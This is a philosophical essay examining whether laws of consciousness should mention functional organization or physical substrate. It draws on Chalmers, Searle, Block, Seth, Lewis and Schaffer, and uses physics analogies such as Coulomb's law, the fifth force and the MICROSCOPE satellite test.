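| Pairing | Red state | Yellow state | Green state | Blue state | Purple state | Neighbours preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | red | yellow | green | blue | purple | Yes |
| Shifted by one | yellow | green | blue | purple | red | Yes |
| Mirrored | blue | green | yellow | red | purple | Yes |
| Red and blue exchanged alone | blue | yellow | green | red | purple | No |

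The last pairing fails because the red and yellow states are neighbours, but blue and yellow experiences are not. A pairing that exchanges red and blue also has to exchange yellow and green, as the mirrored pairing does.

The same calculation shows why the match looks too detailed to be an accident. If all 120 pairings were equally likely, the chance of preserving the neighbours by luck would be one in twelve. With twelve hues instead of five, only 24 of the 479,001,600 pairings would preserve them, or about one in 20 million. Nobody has any reason to think that all pairings are equally likely, so these figures aren't real probabilities. But they do show how quickly luck becomes a poor explanation as the structure becomes more detailed.

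The fraction of pairings that survive becomes tiny, but their number rises from 10 to 24 because a larger circle has more positions to which we can rotate it. So adding more hues of the same kind will never single out the ordinary pairing.

### Inverted spectra

The mirrored pairing is a small-scale version of an inverted spectrum, the colour case of inverted qualia. Red and blue experiences swap places and the others shift to fit, but the person still calls tomatoes "red" and agrees with everyone else about which colours are similar. For the full three-dimensional colour space, Chalmers suggests swapping the red–green axis with the yellow–blue axis.

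One objection is that real colour space is too lopsided for this. The five hues were evenly spaced. If people could instead distinguish twenty shades between purple and red but only ten between every other pair of neighbours, only two of the ten pairings would preserve the spacing. These are the ordinary pairing and one that exchanges purple with red and yellow with blue. If all five gaps were different, only the ordinary pairing would preserve the spacing. Human colour vision does seem uneven. People can apparently distinguish more shades of red than of yellow, and some colours seem warm and others cool, which affects how people react to them.

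Chalmers has three replies. First, there is no contradiction in someone reacting warmly to a colour that feels cool. This may show that such an inversion is logically possible, but the inversion would not preserve structure, because the warm reaction and the cool feeling would no longer match. Second, red might go with an experience outside the ordinary human range, such as a "warm" blue. Third, and he thinks this is perhaps the most compelling reply, some creature could have a symmetrical colour space even if ours is asymmetrical. For example, a creature might see exactly two colours, A and B, with no structure in its colour space beyond the difference between them. Its states could be paired with its experiences in two ways, and both would preserve that difference.

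He concludes that structural coherence leaves out what he calls the intrinsic nature of an experience, such as the redness of red. He still holds that functional isomorphs have the same experiences, but structural coherence allows more than one pairing of experience with awareness, so something else has to determine which one holds.

That further law could mention the substrate. If neurons always produced the ordinary pairing and silicon the mirrored one, structural coherence would hold for both a person and their silicon isomorph, but organizational invariance would be false.

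Something similar may happen among people. Chalmers mentions work by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin on two genetic abnormalities. In one, the long-wavelength cones respond like medium-wavelength cones, and in the other the reverse happens. Either alone causes red–green colour blindness. A person with both would behave very much like someone with normal vision, but might see red where others see green. This suggests that structural coherence can hold while the qualities of experience vary. It wouldn't refute organizational invariance, because signals about red and green would take different routes through that person's visual system, so the person's fine-grained organization would presumably differ from other people's.

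### Matching awareness and being enough for experience

The inversion cases assume that both systems have experiences. Whether a silicon isomorph has any is a further question, and here it is easy to confuse a weaker claim with a stronger one. The weaker claim is that if a system is conscious, its experience has the structure of its awareness. The stronger claim is that any system with awareness is conscious, whatever its material.

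The detailed match that people find in their own case supports the weaker claim much more than the stronger one. Under one possible law, awareness gives rise to experience only in living neurons, and the experience always has the structure of the awareness. This law would explain why human colour experience has three dimensions, and it would permit the inference about bats and the usual methods for finding neural correlates. But under the same law, a silicon isomorph would have three-dimensional colour awareness and no colour experience. This is consistent with the weaker claim, because the isomorph would have no experience whose structure could fail to match its awareness.

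It would violate the principle as Chalmers states it, since he holds that the structure of awareness always has a counterpart in experience. But reading the principle that way already assumes that every system with awareness is conscious. Chalmers recognizes that it is "more difficult" to establish that awareness is sufficient for consciousness, and to do so he argues that an X-factor would needlessly complicate the laws. The structural match gives him a more detailed regularity to explain, but extending that regularity from human brains to systems made of any other material still depends on simplicity.

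Some theorists also reject the weaker claim, because they think experience matches something other than awareness. One such view is integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) match the parts of an experience and the relations between them with causal distinctions and relations in the substrate. They predict that changing this causal structure will change what a person experiences, even if brain activity and behaviour stay much the same. If they are right, two people could have the same information available for the same uses and still have experiences with different structures.

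## The reply that physics has laws about specific quantities

Chalmers objects to a clause about neurons because it complicates the laws of consciousness without explaining anything. But physicists don't object to a law just because it singles out one feature of matter. One of their best-known laws is about mass and another is about charge, and two particles with almost the same mass can behave quite differently because only one has charge. There might also be a law about some physical quantity that goes with experience in the brain.

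### Mass and charge

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force with which two bodies attract each other:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Coulomb's law gives the force between two charged bodies at rest:

F = k q₁q₂ / r²

Coulomb's law has the same form as Newton's law of gravitation, with the charges q₁ and q₂ in place of the masses and a different constant, k. Charges with the same sign repel each other, and charges with opposite signs attract.

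This table lists the relevant properties of the three particles that make up atoms. The last column, baryon number, counts protons and neutrons.

| Particle | Mass (10⁻²⁷ kg) | Charge (in units of the proton's) | Baryon number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proton | 1.6726 | +1 | 1 |
| Neutron | 1.6749 | 0 | 1 |
| Electron | 0.0009 | −1 | 0 |

The neutron is only about 0.14 percent heavier than the proton. Suppose we put each in turn a nanometre from another proton. The gravitational force is almost the same in both cases. Coulomb's law gives a repulsive force on the proton about 10³⁶ times as strong as the gravitational attraction, and no force on the neutron.

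A law can be selective without being ad hoc. Coulomb's law is about charge, so it needs no special exception for neutrons, which have no net charge. The law's focus on charge might seem arbitrary to someone who expected every force to depend on mass, but physicists didn't invent charge to deal with one particle. Charge also helps to explain lightning, chemical bonds and the current in a wire.

Neither law mentions functional organization. The three neurons and the three memory cells realize the same toy circuit, but they have different masses, so the Earth pulls on them with different forces. Chalmers models his search for psychophysical laws on physics, which offers a precedent for simple laws but not for laws that mention organization.

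Chalmers might answer that mass and charge are more like organization than they seem. *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* describes both as complex dispositions. To have mass, for example, is to resist acceleration in a certain way. On this account, physics describes what a quantity does and leaves open what it is in itself. But a functional organization also leaves out much of what a quantity does. It specifies which state follows which, and two devices can have the same sequence of states even if the forces between their parts are very different. So even if charge is nothing but a disposition, functional isomorphs don't have to share it.

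In the same article, Chalmers considers Bertrand Russell's idea that the intrinsic nature of physical quantities might be experience, or might be something from which experience is built. If so, the basic link between experience and the physical world could involve quantities such as mass and charge. Chalmers prefers to combine Russell's idea with his own proposal about information, but a defender of substrate-keyed laws could use it to support those laws instead.

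### Adding a condition to awareness, or replacing awareness

The comparison with charge supports some substrate-keyed laws much more than others. In Coulomb's law, charge is the only condition for the force, and mass plays no part. A law of consciousness on the same model would state that some quantity Q gives rise to experience, without mentioning awareness. Awareness would accompany experience in human beings only because Q accompanies awareness in human brains.

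The table compares this law with two others, assuming in each row that nothing else produces experience.

| Law | Awake person (aware, has Q) | Isomorph without Q (aware, lacks Q) | Q in a dish (not aware, has Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness gives experience | Experience | Experience | No experience |
| Awareness plus Q gives experience | Experience | No experience | No experience |
| Q gives experience | Experience | No experience | Experience |

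The X-factor argument works well against "awareness plus Q", where Q is an extra clause, but not against "Q gives experience", where Q is the whole condition. Anyone who proposes Q as a replacement has to reject Chalmers's claim that awareness is necessary for consciousness, because they think that Q would produce experience even in a dish. (The exception would be a Q that could never occur without awareness.)

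Only parsimony supports that claim, so the defender can reject it without contradicting any evidence. But rejecting it commits the defender to experiences that nobody could ever detect. Chalmers can't easily object to this, since he takes seriously the idea that thermostats are conscious.

His point about the 40-hertz oscillations is a better objection, because it applies to any other Q. We would have picked out Q by its connection with awareness and then claimed that the connection didn't matter. The objection isn't about simplicity, so pointing to Coulomb's law doesn't answer it.

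A replacement also has to be present whenever a person is aware of something, whether they are seeing, hearing or in pain. Chalmers warns that neuroscientists may find no simple physical description that fits all the relevant processes, even within vision. Perhaps the processes have only their function in common. If that were true of the whole brain, there would be no Q to put in the law, and the comparison with charge would not apply.

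### The fifth force

Physicists have considered whether what a body is made of affects how it falls. In 1986 Ephraim Fischbach and four colleagues suggested that a "fifth force" acts alongside gravity, electromagnetism and the two forces inside atomic nuclei. They had reexamined measurements by the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös and two collaborators, published in 1922, which compared how samples of different materials responded to the Earth's gravity. The small differences between the samples seemed to follow a pattern. *The Eötvös Paradox* (2019) adds that odd results with short-lived particles called K-mesons partly motivated the suggestion.

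Fischbach and Talmadge (1996), in *Ten Years of the Fifth Force*, give the energy that such a force would add between two bodies:

V₅ = f² B₁B₂ e^(−r/λ) / r

B₁ and B₂ are the bodies' baryon numbers, which count the protons and neutrons in each. The constant f sets the strength of the force, and λ sets its range, because the exponential term makes the force negligible at distances much greater than λ.

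Baryon number is not exactly proportional to mass, although protons and neutrons make up nearly all the mass of an atom. The energy that binds a nucleus together reduces its mass by an amount that varies from element to element. As a result, a kilogram of titanium contains about 0.09 percent more protons and neutrons than a kilogram of platinum. If the fifth force existed, the two metals would fall at very slightly different rates.

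This is very different from an exception for gold in Newton's third law. The equation has a term for a quantity that every material has in a definite amount, not for any particular metal. Physicists could therefore calculate what gold, titanium or water ought to do, and they then checked by experiment.

Some early results seemed to support the proposal. In 1987 Peter Thieberger reported that a hollow copper sphere floating in a tank of water near a cliff moved roughly at right angles to the cliff face, as it might have if the fifth force were acting on it. In the same year, Paul Boynton and colleagues hung a pendant made of different materials near a cliff and found that its rate of oscillation depended on which way it faced. But more sensitive experiments did not confirm Thieberger's result, and Fischbach and Talmadge suggest that currents in the water may have moved his sphere. Boynton's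 group repeated their experiment with a better pendant and saw no effect. The first pendant had probably contained a small magnetic impurity.

By 1996 Fischbach and Talmadge, who had helped to propose the force, had concluded that there was no compelling evidence for it. They still couldn't explain the original Eötvös data, and nobody had found a serious flaw in that experiment. McDuffie, Fischbach and colleagues (2021) later reanalysed an experiment from 1923 in *Indications of a Fifth Force Coupling to Baryon Number* and argued that its combined data show a similar pattern. But Krause, Bertaux and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Phenomenological Implications of a Magnetic 5th Force*, which Fischbach co-wrote, that modern experiments have not supported the Eötvös results.

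The fifth force is probably not real, but physicists didn't reject it for making the law of gravity more complicated. They had a reason to suspect that composition mattered, a precise quantity that might be responsible, and a way to test this.

### Gravity and composition

Gravity does seem to affect all materials in the same way, and physicists have tested this more and more precisely. Eötvös's group compared materials with a precision of about five parts in a billion. The most precise test so far used the French-led MICROSCOPE satellite, which operated from 2016 to 2018.

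*MICROSCOPE mission* (Touboul, Métris and colleagues, 2022) describes a satellite that carried two hollow cylinders, one inside the other, as it fell freely around the Earth. The inner cylinder was a platinum alloy and the outer one a titanium alloy. Electrostatic forces held them in place relative to each other. If one metal fell slightly faster, the instrument would need a different force to keep that cylinder in position. A second instrument carried two platinum cylinders as a control.

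The team expressed the result as an Eötvös ratio, which is the difference between the two accelerations divided by their average:

η = 2(a₁ − a₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

A ratio of zero means that both metals fall at the same rate. The measured ratio for titanium and platinum was −1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a statistical uncertainty of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and a systematic uncertainty of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is consistent with zero. If their accelerations really differed by three parts in 10¹⁵, one metal would be about half a millimetre ahead after both had fallen the distance from the Earth to the Sun. For the two platinum cylinders, the ratio was 0.0 ± 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, counting only statistical uncertainty. A companion paper, *Result of the MICROSCOPE Weak Equivalence Principle test* (2022), reports an almost hundredfold improvement over the best earlier test of this kind.

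Physicists knew that simple laws are attractive, but they still spent years on experiments to establish that gravity affects platinum and titanium alike. Some theories that try to unify gravity with the other forces predict tiny differences between materials, and Touboul and colleagues were looking for them.

The outcome gives Chalmers some support. Anyone who favored the simpler law in 1986 would have been right, and favoring laws that leave out composition may be right for consciousness too. But nobody can yet test whether composition matters to consciousness, as MICROSCOPE did for gravity.

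The result is also less like organizational invariance than it may seem, because gravity depends on mass even though it doesn't depend on composition. If consciousness worked like gravity, it might occur in both neurons and silicon but still require enough of some physical quantity, which a particular silicon isomorph might not have.

### Searle and the powers of the brain

The philosopher John Searle reviewed *The Conscious Mind* in The New York Review of Books in 1997 and called it "a mass of confusions". In his view, brains cause consciousness through their particular biological structures and processes, much as other organs carry out digestion. Anything else that caused consciousness would need causal powers at least equal to the minimum that brains need to cause it.

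Searle allows that an artificial brain might use silicon chips or vacuum tubes instead of neurons, so long as it reached the brain's threshold for causing consciousness. He compares the brain to a petrol engine. A diesel engine can drive the same car just as fast if its power output is at least as great.

Laws that mention only organization leave out physical quantities such as power. A computer could simulate an engine with a state for every position of every piston, but the simulation would not move a car, because copying the pattern of the engine's states does not produce power. If consciousness requires a physical quantity like power, copying the brain's organization might not produce that quantity either.

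But we can measure an engine's output on a test bench without finding out how fast the car goes, and nobody has a comparable way to measure the brain's power to produce experience. Searle admits that we don't know the details of how brains produce it. Until someone describes this power independently of the experience it produces, the proposed law is a tautology: whatever can produce experience can produce experience. Coulomb's law would have the same problem if "charge" meant only "whatever makes things obey Coulomb's law".

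Searle objects more specifically that "thermostat" doesn't name a type of physical object. A thermostat may be a strip of two metals, a column of mercury that completes a circuit, or a person who watches a thermometer and turns the furnace on and off. He sees nothing about thermostats as a class that could explain how they would produce experience.

### What realizations of an organization have in common

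Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, uses a vending machine to illustrate a similar problem. The machine sells a Coke for a dime (ten cents). If it receives a nickel (five cents), it goes into a second state, in which another nickel buys a Coke and a dime buys a Coke with a nickel in change. Anything with two states related in this way realizes the machine's organization. Block challenges the reader to think of a physical property that all such machines have and nothing else does.

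He notes that a difference in materials is not enough to make the point, because very different materials can share a physical quantity. A wooden spoon and a metal one, for example, can be at the same temperature, since their molecules can have the same average kinetic energy. For the vending machine, however, it is hard to think of even a remotely plausible candidate for a shared quantity.

Block's challenge suggests that if Q is an ordinary physical quantity, some isomorphs of a conscious brain will almost certainly lack it. A defender of a law about Q should then expect organizational invariance to be false. This makes it harder to reconcile the rival laws by deriving that principle from the law about Q.

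Block's best-known example is a robot with a hollow head full of little men. The robot's senses control a bank of lights inside the head. Each man has one simple job. For example, whenever the card on the wall shows "G" and light 17 comes on, one man presses a certain button and changes the card. Together the men follow the same table of states as a person. Block used the example to argue that functionalism attributes minds to things that don't have them, a fault he calls liberalism. The opposite fault, which he calls chauvinism, is to deny minds to things that have them, and he thinks theories that identify pain with a brain state risk it.

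Chalmers finds a conscious robot no harder to believe in than a conscious brain. He argues that nobody would have guessed that grey matter could produce experience, and that if the population of China acted out a brain's organization, sped up a million times and shrunk to the size of a head, it would look a lot like a brain with little people in place of neurons. But Block points out that we know neurons can produce experience. The intuition that little people couldn't is weak evidence for a law that mentions substrate, and the intuition that they could do so just as well as neurons is also weak evidence for a law that mentions organization.

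### Electromagnetic fields

Unlike Searle and Block, the geneticist Johnjoe McFadden offers a quantity to put in the law. Since the early 2000s, he has developed a theory that ties consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field. Firing neurons generate this field, and McFadden thinks it also influences when neurons fire.

Of the quantities seriously proposed, the electromagnetic field is the most like charge. It is already part of basic physics, so a law that mentioned it would not need a new quantity invented just to exclude silicon. Such a law also would not exclude silicon by definition, since chips have electromagnetic fields too.

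On the other hand, toasters and radio masts also have electromagnetic fields. A law would have to specify which features of a field matter, and the field of a brain tasting lemon is about as complicated as the brain. McFadden narrows the condition by tying consciousness to the part of the field that influences motor neurons, and through them what a person says and does. That seems sensible, but it brings back something close to awareness. The condition is now a certain influence on behaviour exerted by a field, and Chalmers can ask what mentioning the field adds. To avoid the question, a field theorist would have to accept that some fields produce experience without influencing any behaviour.

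### Biological views since 2025

Other recent theorists link consciousness to life rather than to a quantity. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, first published in 2025, Seth defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't think life has to be based on carbon. He argues mainly against computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness.

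Many of Seth's arguments concern how hard it would be to separate what a brain does from what it is made of. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by spreading freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places, as the philosopher Rosa Cao has argued. Some of the electrical spikes in neurons seem to protect them from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so a neuron's signalling is hard to separate from its metabolism. Seth also considers processes that a digital computer can only approximate, including continuous electromagnetic fields and the precise timing of events. A digital computation depends on the order of its steps but not on how long they take.

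These arguments may show that nobody will ever build a silicon isomorph of a brain, but they don't show that one would lack experience. Chalmers says that if silicon isomorphs are impossible, his principle just applies to fewer things. If nitric oxide affects how neurons respond to one another, a complete account of the brain's organization may have to include those effects, in which case the principle would cover only systems that reproduced them.

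A keynote abstract from the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP 2026) takes this idea further, proposing that in living, conscious beings, what the parts do and what they are made of are "inextricably related". If neither can occur without the other, the rival laws will agree about every system that could exist.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes a more modest form of biological naturalism from a bolder one. On the more modest view, ordinary computers will never match the broad abilities of a conscious animal. On the bolder view, a computer could match those abilities and still have no experience, because it lacks some finer-grained process. He reads the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith as holding the more modest view and Searle as holding the bolder one, and thinks that Block explores both.

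Even the bolder view may be compatible with organizational invariance. Schwitzgebel has in mind abilities such as storing long-term memories or finding the edges of an object in an image. Chalmers requires isomorphs to match in much more detail, often down to single neurons. If the missing process is part of how neurons affect one another, a computer without it isn't an isomorph. The bolder view contradicts Chalmers only if the material would matter even after all of the organization had been copied.

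According to the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block has recently argued that computations in the brain rest on biological processes that are not themselves computations, and that theorists have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires these processes. He grants that the processes just below a computation may also be computations, but thinks that if we keep going down we eventually reach something that isn't. ESPP describes Block's question as whether the computational role or the material that fills it determines consciousness. If both are necessary, the material is an added condition and the X-factor argument applies. If only the material matters, it replaces the role.

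Schwitzgebel objects that the bolder view makes consciousness oddly irrelevant to psychology, since two creatures could learn, cooperate and plan equally well even if only one had any experience. The objection has real force against someone who expects experience to help explain behaviour. It has less force against a dualist who agrees with Chalmers that physics can explain everything people do. Such a dualist already accepts that a zombie would behave just as a person does, but must still explain why nature links experience to something other than awareness.

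### What a dualist can borrow

None of these theorists is a naturalistic dualist. Searle rejects both dualism and functionalism. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) describes Seth as a leading proponent of the materialist theory of consciousness. Block is a physicalist. McFadden calls his theory a kind of dualism, but he means a dualism of matter and energy, both of which are physical.

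A dualist can still borrow their views on which physical condition goes with experience. Searle says that certain powers of the brain cause consciousness, and a dualist can say instead that a psychophysical law links those powers to experience. A dualist can likewise propose a law that links experience to McFadden's field or Block's biological processes.

A dualist can't use the comparison with digestion in the same way, because no further law is needed to link the stomach and its enzymes to digestion. If consciousness were like that, there would be no psychophysical laws to argue about. So a dualist who prefers a biological law needs another reason to think that biology matters, and the theorists who have supplied most of the biological detail were trying to explain consciousness without psychophysical laws.

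### Neurons are not like charge, but neither is organization

The conditions that people have proposed are of very different sorts, and only some of them resemble the quantities in Newton's and Coulomb's laws.

| Sort of condition | Examples | Do known basic laws of physics mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic quantity | Mass, charge, the electromagnetic field | Yes |
| Chemical or biological kind | Neurons, cell-based biology, life | No |
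| Arbitrary condition | Being Australian, being David Chalmers | No |
| Functional organization | The fine-grained organization of a human brain | No |

Some proposals combine two sorts. Penrose and Hameroff's theory, for example, takes quantum collapse from basic physics and microtubules from cell biology.

Chalmers's side can fairly reply that neurons, unlike charge, would be a very surprising thing to find in a basic law of nature. Every particle has a definite charge, which physicists can state as a single number. A neuron is a cell with thousands of kinds of protein and a long evolutionary history, and biologists recognize it partly by what it does.

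The ancient Greeks, for example, knew that amber attracts bits of straw after someone rubs it. Someone who knew of no other material that does this might have proposed a law about amber. In 1600 William Gilbert reported that glass, sulphur and many other substances do the same, and the law that physicists eventually found is about electric charge, which all of these materials can carry. If neurons are to consciousness what amber was to electricity, then a law that mentions neurons is a mistake, and a law that mentions only the pattern of causes and effects may be one too.

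Chalmers accepts that the objection to fundamental laws about neurons also applies to fundamental laws about organization. In a reply to the philosopher William Seager, he says that fundamental laws about complex organizations would be as odd as fundamental laws about telephones. He therefore looks for a deeper law, perhaps one about information, from which organizational invariance would follow.

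For this to work, the deeper feature must be the same in all functional isomorphs. Information, as Chalmers defines it, plausibly meets this condition, because it depends only on which differences in a system's state lead to different effects. Charge and field strength do not, since isomorphs can differ in both. So by choosing information for the basic law, Chalmers has already left out the substrate.

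He also sees a problem with choosing information, which is "curiously abstract" for a fundamental theory and does not obviously belong to the basic level of physics. He notes, though, that some ways of understanding physics treat information as fundamental. This is less of a problem for the electromagnetic field, which already appears in basic laws. But Coulomb's law gives the exact force for each amount of charge, while field theorists have no formula that gives the taste of lemon for one field and the smell of coffee for another, and Chalmers has no such formula for information.

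## Whether organization or substrate gives the simpler law

Without exact formulas for fields or information, we can't compare finished theories of consciousness to see which is simpler. Chalmers compares outlines of laws instead, and argues that a clause about neurons makes the outline longer. We could write out both laws and count their conditions, but the count would depend on which words we start with.

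### Counting conditions

Suppose the words we use without defining them include "aware" and "neural". Then the law based on organization has one condition and the law based on substrate has two, as Chalmers would expect.

Now imagine a language with no basic word for awareness in general. Its speakers call something "naware" if it is aware and neural, and "saware" if it is aware but not neural. They can state both laws, but the lengths come out the other way round:

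| Basic words | Organization-keyed law | Substrate-keyed law |
|---|---|---|
| "aware", "neural" | A thing has experience exactly when it is aware. | A thing has experience exactly when it is aware and neural. |
| "naware", "saware" | A thing has experience exactly when it is naware or saware. | A thing has experience exactly when it is naware. |

The translation doesn't change what either law implies. In both languages, a silicon system with the same organization as a conscious brain has experience under the law that mentions organization, but not under the law that mentions substrate.

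We might complain that "naware" is short only because it combines two conditions in one word. Speakers of the other language could reply that "aware" is the odd word, because it groups the naware with the saware. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this kind of puzzle famous with "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, and we can't tell by logic alone which word to use to predict the colour of the next one.

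Any theory can be reduced to one short axiom, as Lewis (1983) points out in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. We can introduce a word F that applies to everything in the possible worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in any other world. The axiom "Everything is F" then implies the whole theory. With a suitable F, those three words would be equivalent to a vast list of brain states and their experiences.

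### Natural properties and best systems

Lewis's remedy is to compare theories for simplicity only after writing each of them in a language whose basic words name perfectly natural properties. He needs this restriction because he holds that for any set of actual and possible things, there is a property that belongs to exactly the members of that set (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*). Most of these properties are useless for describing nature. The perfectly natural ones mark its basic similarities, and mass and charge are the usual examples.

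According to Lewis's best-system theory, the laws of nature are the regularities that belong to the best system, which is the true description of the world that best balances simplicity and strength. A description's strength is the amount of information it contains. Sider (2024), who defends the theory in *Accept no substitutes*, describes two candidates that do badly. "Everything is identical to itself" is very simple but contains no information about the world. A record of the value of every field at every point contains a great deal of information but is far too long to be simple.

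A law can still use a word for a less natural property if that word has a short definition. Newton's second law is usually written F = ma, where F is force, m is mass and a is acceleration. Suppose that position and time are basic but acceleration isn't. We can then replace a with its definition, the second derivative of position x with respect to time t:

F = m d²x/dt²

The law is almost as short as before. But if a law uses a word whose definition runs to thousands of pages, it only looks short.

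Some philosophers object that nothing guarantees that physicists use the perfectly natural properties. Sider replies that physicists can follow the best methods and still be wrong about this, as about anything else. Lewis thinks that scientists discover natural properties and laws together. For example, physicists posited the "colours" of quarks because they could not find satisfactory laws without them.

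A dualist might try to defend organization in the same way. If the best laws of experience needed organization, that would be a reason to count it as a natural property, even though physicists don't use it. But someone would have to find those laws first, and a defender of biological laws could make the same argument for neurons.

### How awareness, neurons and field strength compare

Electromagnetic field strength does best by Lewis's standard. The electric field at a point is the force per unit charge on a small charge placed there, so even if it isn't basic, it can be defined in one line. A definition of "neuron" in terms of particles and fields would have to cover every cell that biologists count as a neuron, and nobody has tried to write one.

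"Awareness" needs definitions of information, direct availability and control, and it has no precise boundary. Gregg Rosenberg's dissertation, *A Place for Consciousness* (1997), illustrates why this is a problem for a basic law. He imagines a law on which a system becomes conscious at a certain level of complexity, and a robot that only just reaches it. An experimenter can switch one of the robot's artificial neurons on and off, which makes its experience return or vanish but barely changes its thoughts or behaviour. A law with a sharp threshold for awareness would permit similar cases, while a law without one would not determine whether some systems are conscious at all.

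So before either law in the table can enter Lewis's competition, we have to replace "aware" and "neural" with their definitions, and the result depends on how we write those definitions. The toy circuit from earlier, which could be made of three neurons or three memory cells, shows the two main ways to write them.

One way to define awareness is to list the physical arrangements that realize the circuit: three neurons connected like this, or three memory cells connected like that, and so on for every other material. With this definition, the law that mentions organization is longer than the law that mentions substrate, because it lists all the same neural arrangements plus the ones made of silicon, beer cans and ping-pong balls.

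The other way is to describe the pattern, in which three parts have two states each and those states depend on one another as the circuit's table specifies. This definition mentions no material, so restricting it to neurons makes it longer. It is clearly better for the toy circuit, since eight rows are shorter than an endless list. This favours Chalmers, but he would still need a rule about what may count as a state, because far too many objects would fit the pattern if any grouping of physical conditions were allowed.

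Lewis restricts only the basic words, not what we define with them, so his restriction doesn't determine which kind of definition we should use. He admits that what makes one formulation simpler than another is still an "unsolved and difficult problem".

Reasonable standards of simplicity could disagree here. A physicist who cares most about using the fewest basic quantities might prefer a law about the electromagnetic field, because the field is already in physics. Another who cares most about avoiding arbitrary cut-offs between materials might prefer a law about patterns. According to Sider, Lewis hoped that in the actual world the same system of laws would win by every reasonable standard. This hope is plausible for physics, which has strong candidates, but not yet for consciousness.

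### Schaffer's problem of the physical correlate

A more serious difficulty affects both sides. Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, a draft paper, argues that naturalistic dualists have nothing suitable to put on the physical side of a fundamental law. His argument has three premises:

1. The physical side of a fundamental law can't be a higher-level property or a widely disjunctive one, meaning a long list of very different alternatives.
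2. To explain the correlations that people observe, the physical side of a psychophysical law has to go with *human* experiences.
3. Nothing meets both requirements.

He concludes that there are no fundamental psychophysical laws.

Schaffer defends the ban on higher-level properties with an example from quantum mechanics. In John von Neumann's version, a physical system normally changes according to one equation but follows a different rule when someone measures it. Physicists and philosophers now widely agree that "measurement" doesn't belong in a fundamental law. Schaffer thinks they would be even quicker to reject a version in which the special rule applied in the presence of life, or when somebody's primary visual cortex became active.

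He then considers a law that links pain to the firing of C-fibres. These are nerve fibres outside the brain that signal injury, and philosophers often use their firing as a stand-in for whatever physical state actually accompanies pain. C-fibre firing is a higher-level property, so a dualist might replace it with a description in terms of particles. But people in pain differ in countless details, so the description would have to be an enormous list of alternative particle arrangements. The list uses only natural terms, but its items have so little in common that observing pain with one arrangement would give no reason to expect it with a very different one.

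A dualist could instead make each item on the list a separate law. Each law would have a natural enough physical side, but there would be an astronomical number of laws. It would also be a coincidence that so many unrelated arrangements all produce pain.

The argument applies to organization as well as to biology:

| Physical side of the law | Natural enough for a fundamental law? | Goes with human pain? |
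|---|---|---|
| C-fibre firing, standing in for the real neural correlate | No, higher-level | Yes |
| A functional role, such as detecting injury and using the information | No, higher-level | Yes |
| A list of all the particle arrangements that realize either of these | No, widely disjunctive | Yes |
| One unit of negative charge | Yes | No |

Schaffer thinks functional terms give the best account of the correlations, but he doesn't think they can appear in fundamental laws. If we accept that organisms other than humans feel pain, as he thinks we should, the list of arrangements gets even longer, and machines would add more.

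Rosenberg similarly argues that cognitive functions and biology are both too vague and complicated for a basic law. He also argues that biology explains nothing extra. A neuron is biologically much the same when it fires during an experience of blue as when it fires during an experience of purple, and the two experiences differ because of the role the firing plays in the whole system.

That conclusion goes too far, because a condition can be necessary for every experience without helping to explain how one experience differs from another. Oxygen, for example, doesn't explain the difference between a candle flame and a forest fire, but neither would burn if we took the oxygen out of the air.

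### Charge and human pain

If higher-level properties don't belong in fundamental laws, the laws could mention basic physical quantities instead, but such laws may not explain human consciousness. Schaffer considers the law that anything with one unit of negative charge is in pain. Charge is about as natural as a physical property can be. The law implies that every electron is in pain, which is hard to believe, but Schaffer's objection is that it doesn't account for pain in people. The relevant charge belongs to a single particle. A person has only a net charge, the sum of the charges of all their particles, and this doesn't rise when they stub a toe. The law therefore can't explain why human pain goes with injury, nerve activity or anything else.

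A law linking consciousness to the electromagnetic field faces a similar problem. The field's strength at a point is natural enough to appear in a basic law, but no headache depends on the field at just one point. The field's configuration across a whole brain is a higher-level property, much like C-fibre firing.

To get from electrons to people, the dualist could add principles about how simple experiences combine. Schaffer raises a dilemma. If these principles are further fundamental laws, he thinks the original problem returns, because the simple experiences that make up one person's pain will be as complicated and varied as the particles. If the principles are stronger than laws, so that the simple experiences could not occur without the person's pain, the dualist has accepted the kind of link they told physicalists was missing. We can conceive of a creature whose electrons each have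 experiences while the creature as a whole feels nothing, just as we can conceive of a zombie.

New combination *laws* may not have to mention complicated human states. Newton's law of gravitation gives the pull between two particles, and physicists work out the Earth's pull on an apple by adding up the pulls of all the particles in the Earth. The rule for adding forces applies to any collection of particles, so physicists don't need a separate law for planets. A rule for combining experiences might likewise apply to any collection of electrons or any region of a field, and give human pain when applied to a human brain.

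Such a law would meet both of Schaffer's requirements, but so far it's only a possibility. Forces add up in a known way because each has a size and a direction. No one has proposed a rule for adding up the experiences of electrons to get a headache, or even said what an electron's experience would be. The rule would also apply to toasters, and to half a brain together with the air beside it, unless some further condition excluded them. So basic quantities are better suited to a fundamental law than neurons or organization, but a law stated in terms of them is much further from explaining human experience.

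Schaffer prefers a physicalist view on which lower-level physical facts ground mental ones, roughly as chemical facts make an organism alive. Grounding links often involve higher-level properties, so neurons or functions can ground pain without breaking his rule about fundamental laws. He admits that his view also has a problem with simplicity, because the links between brains and experiences may be too varied for any compact set of principles to cover.

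### Organization in nonbasic laws

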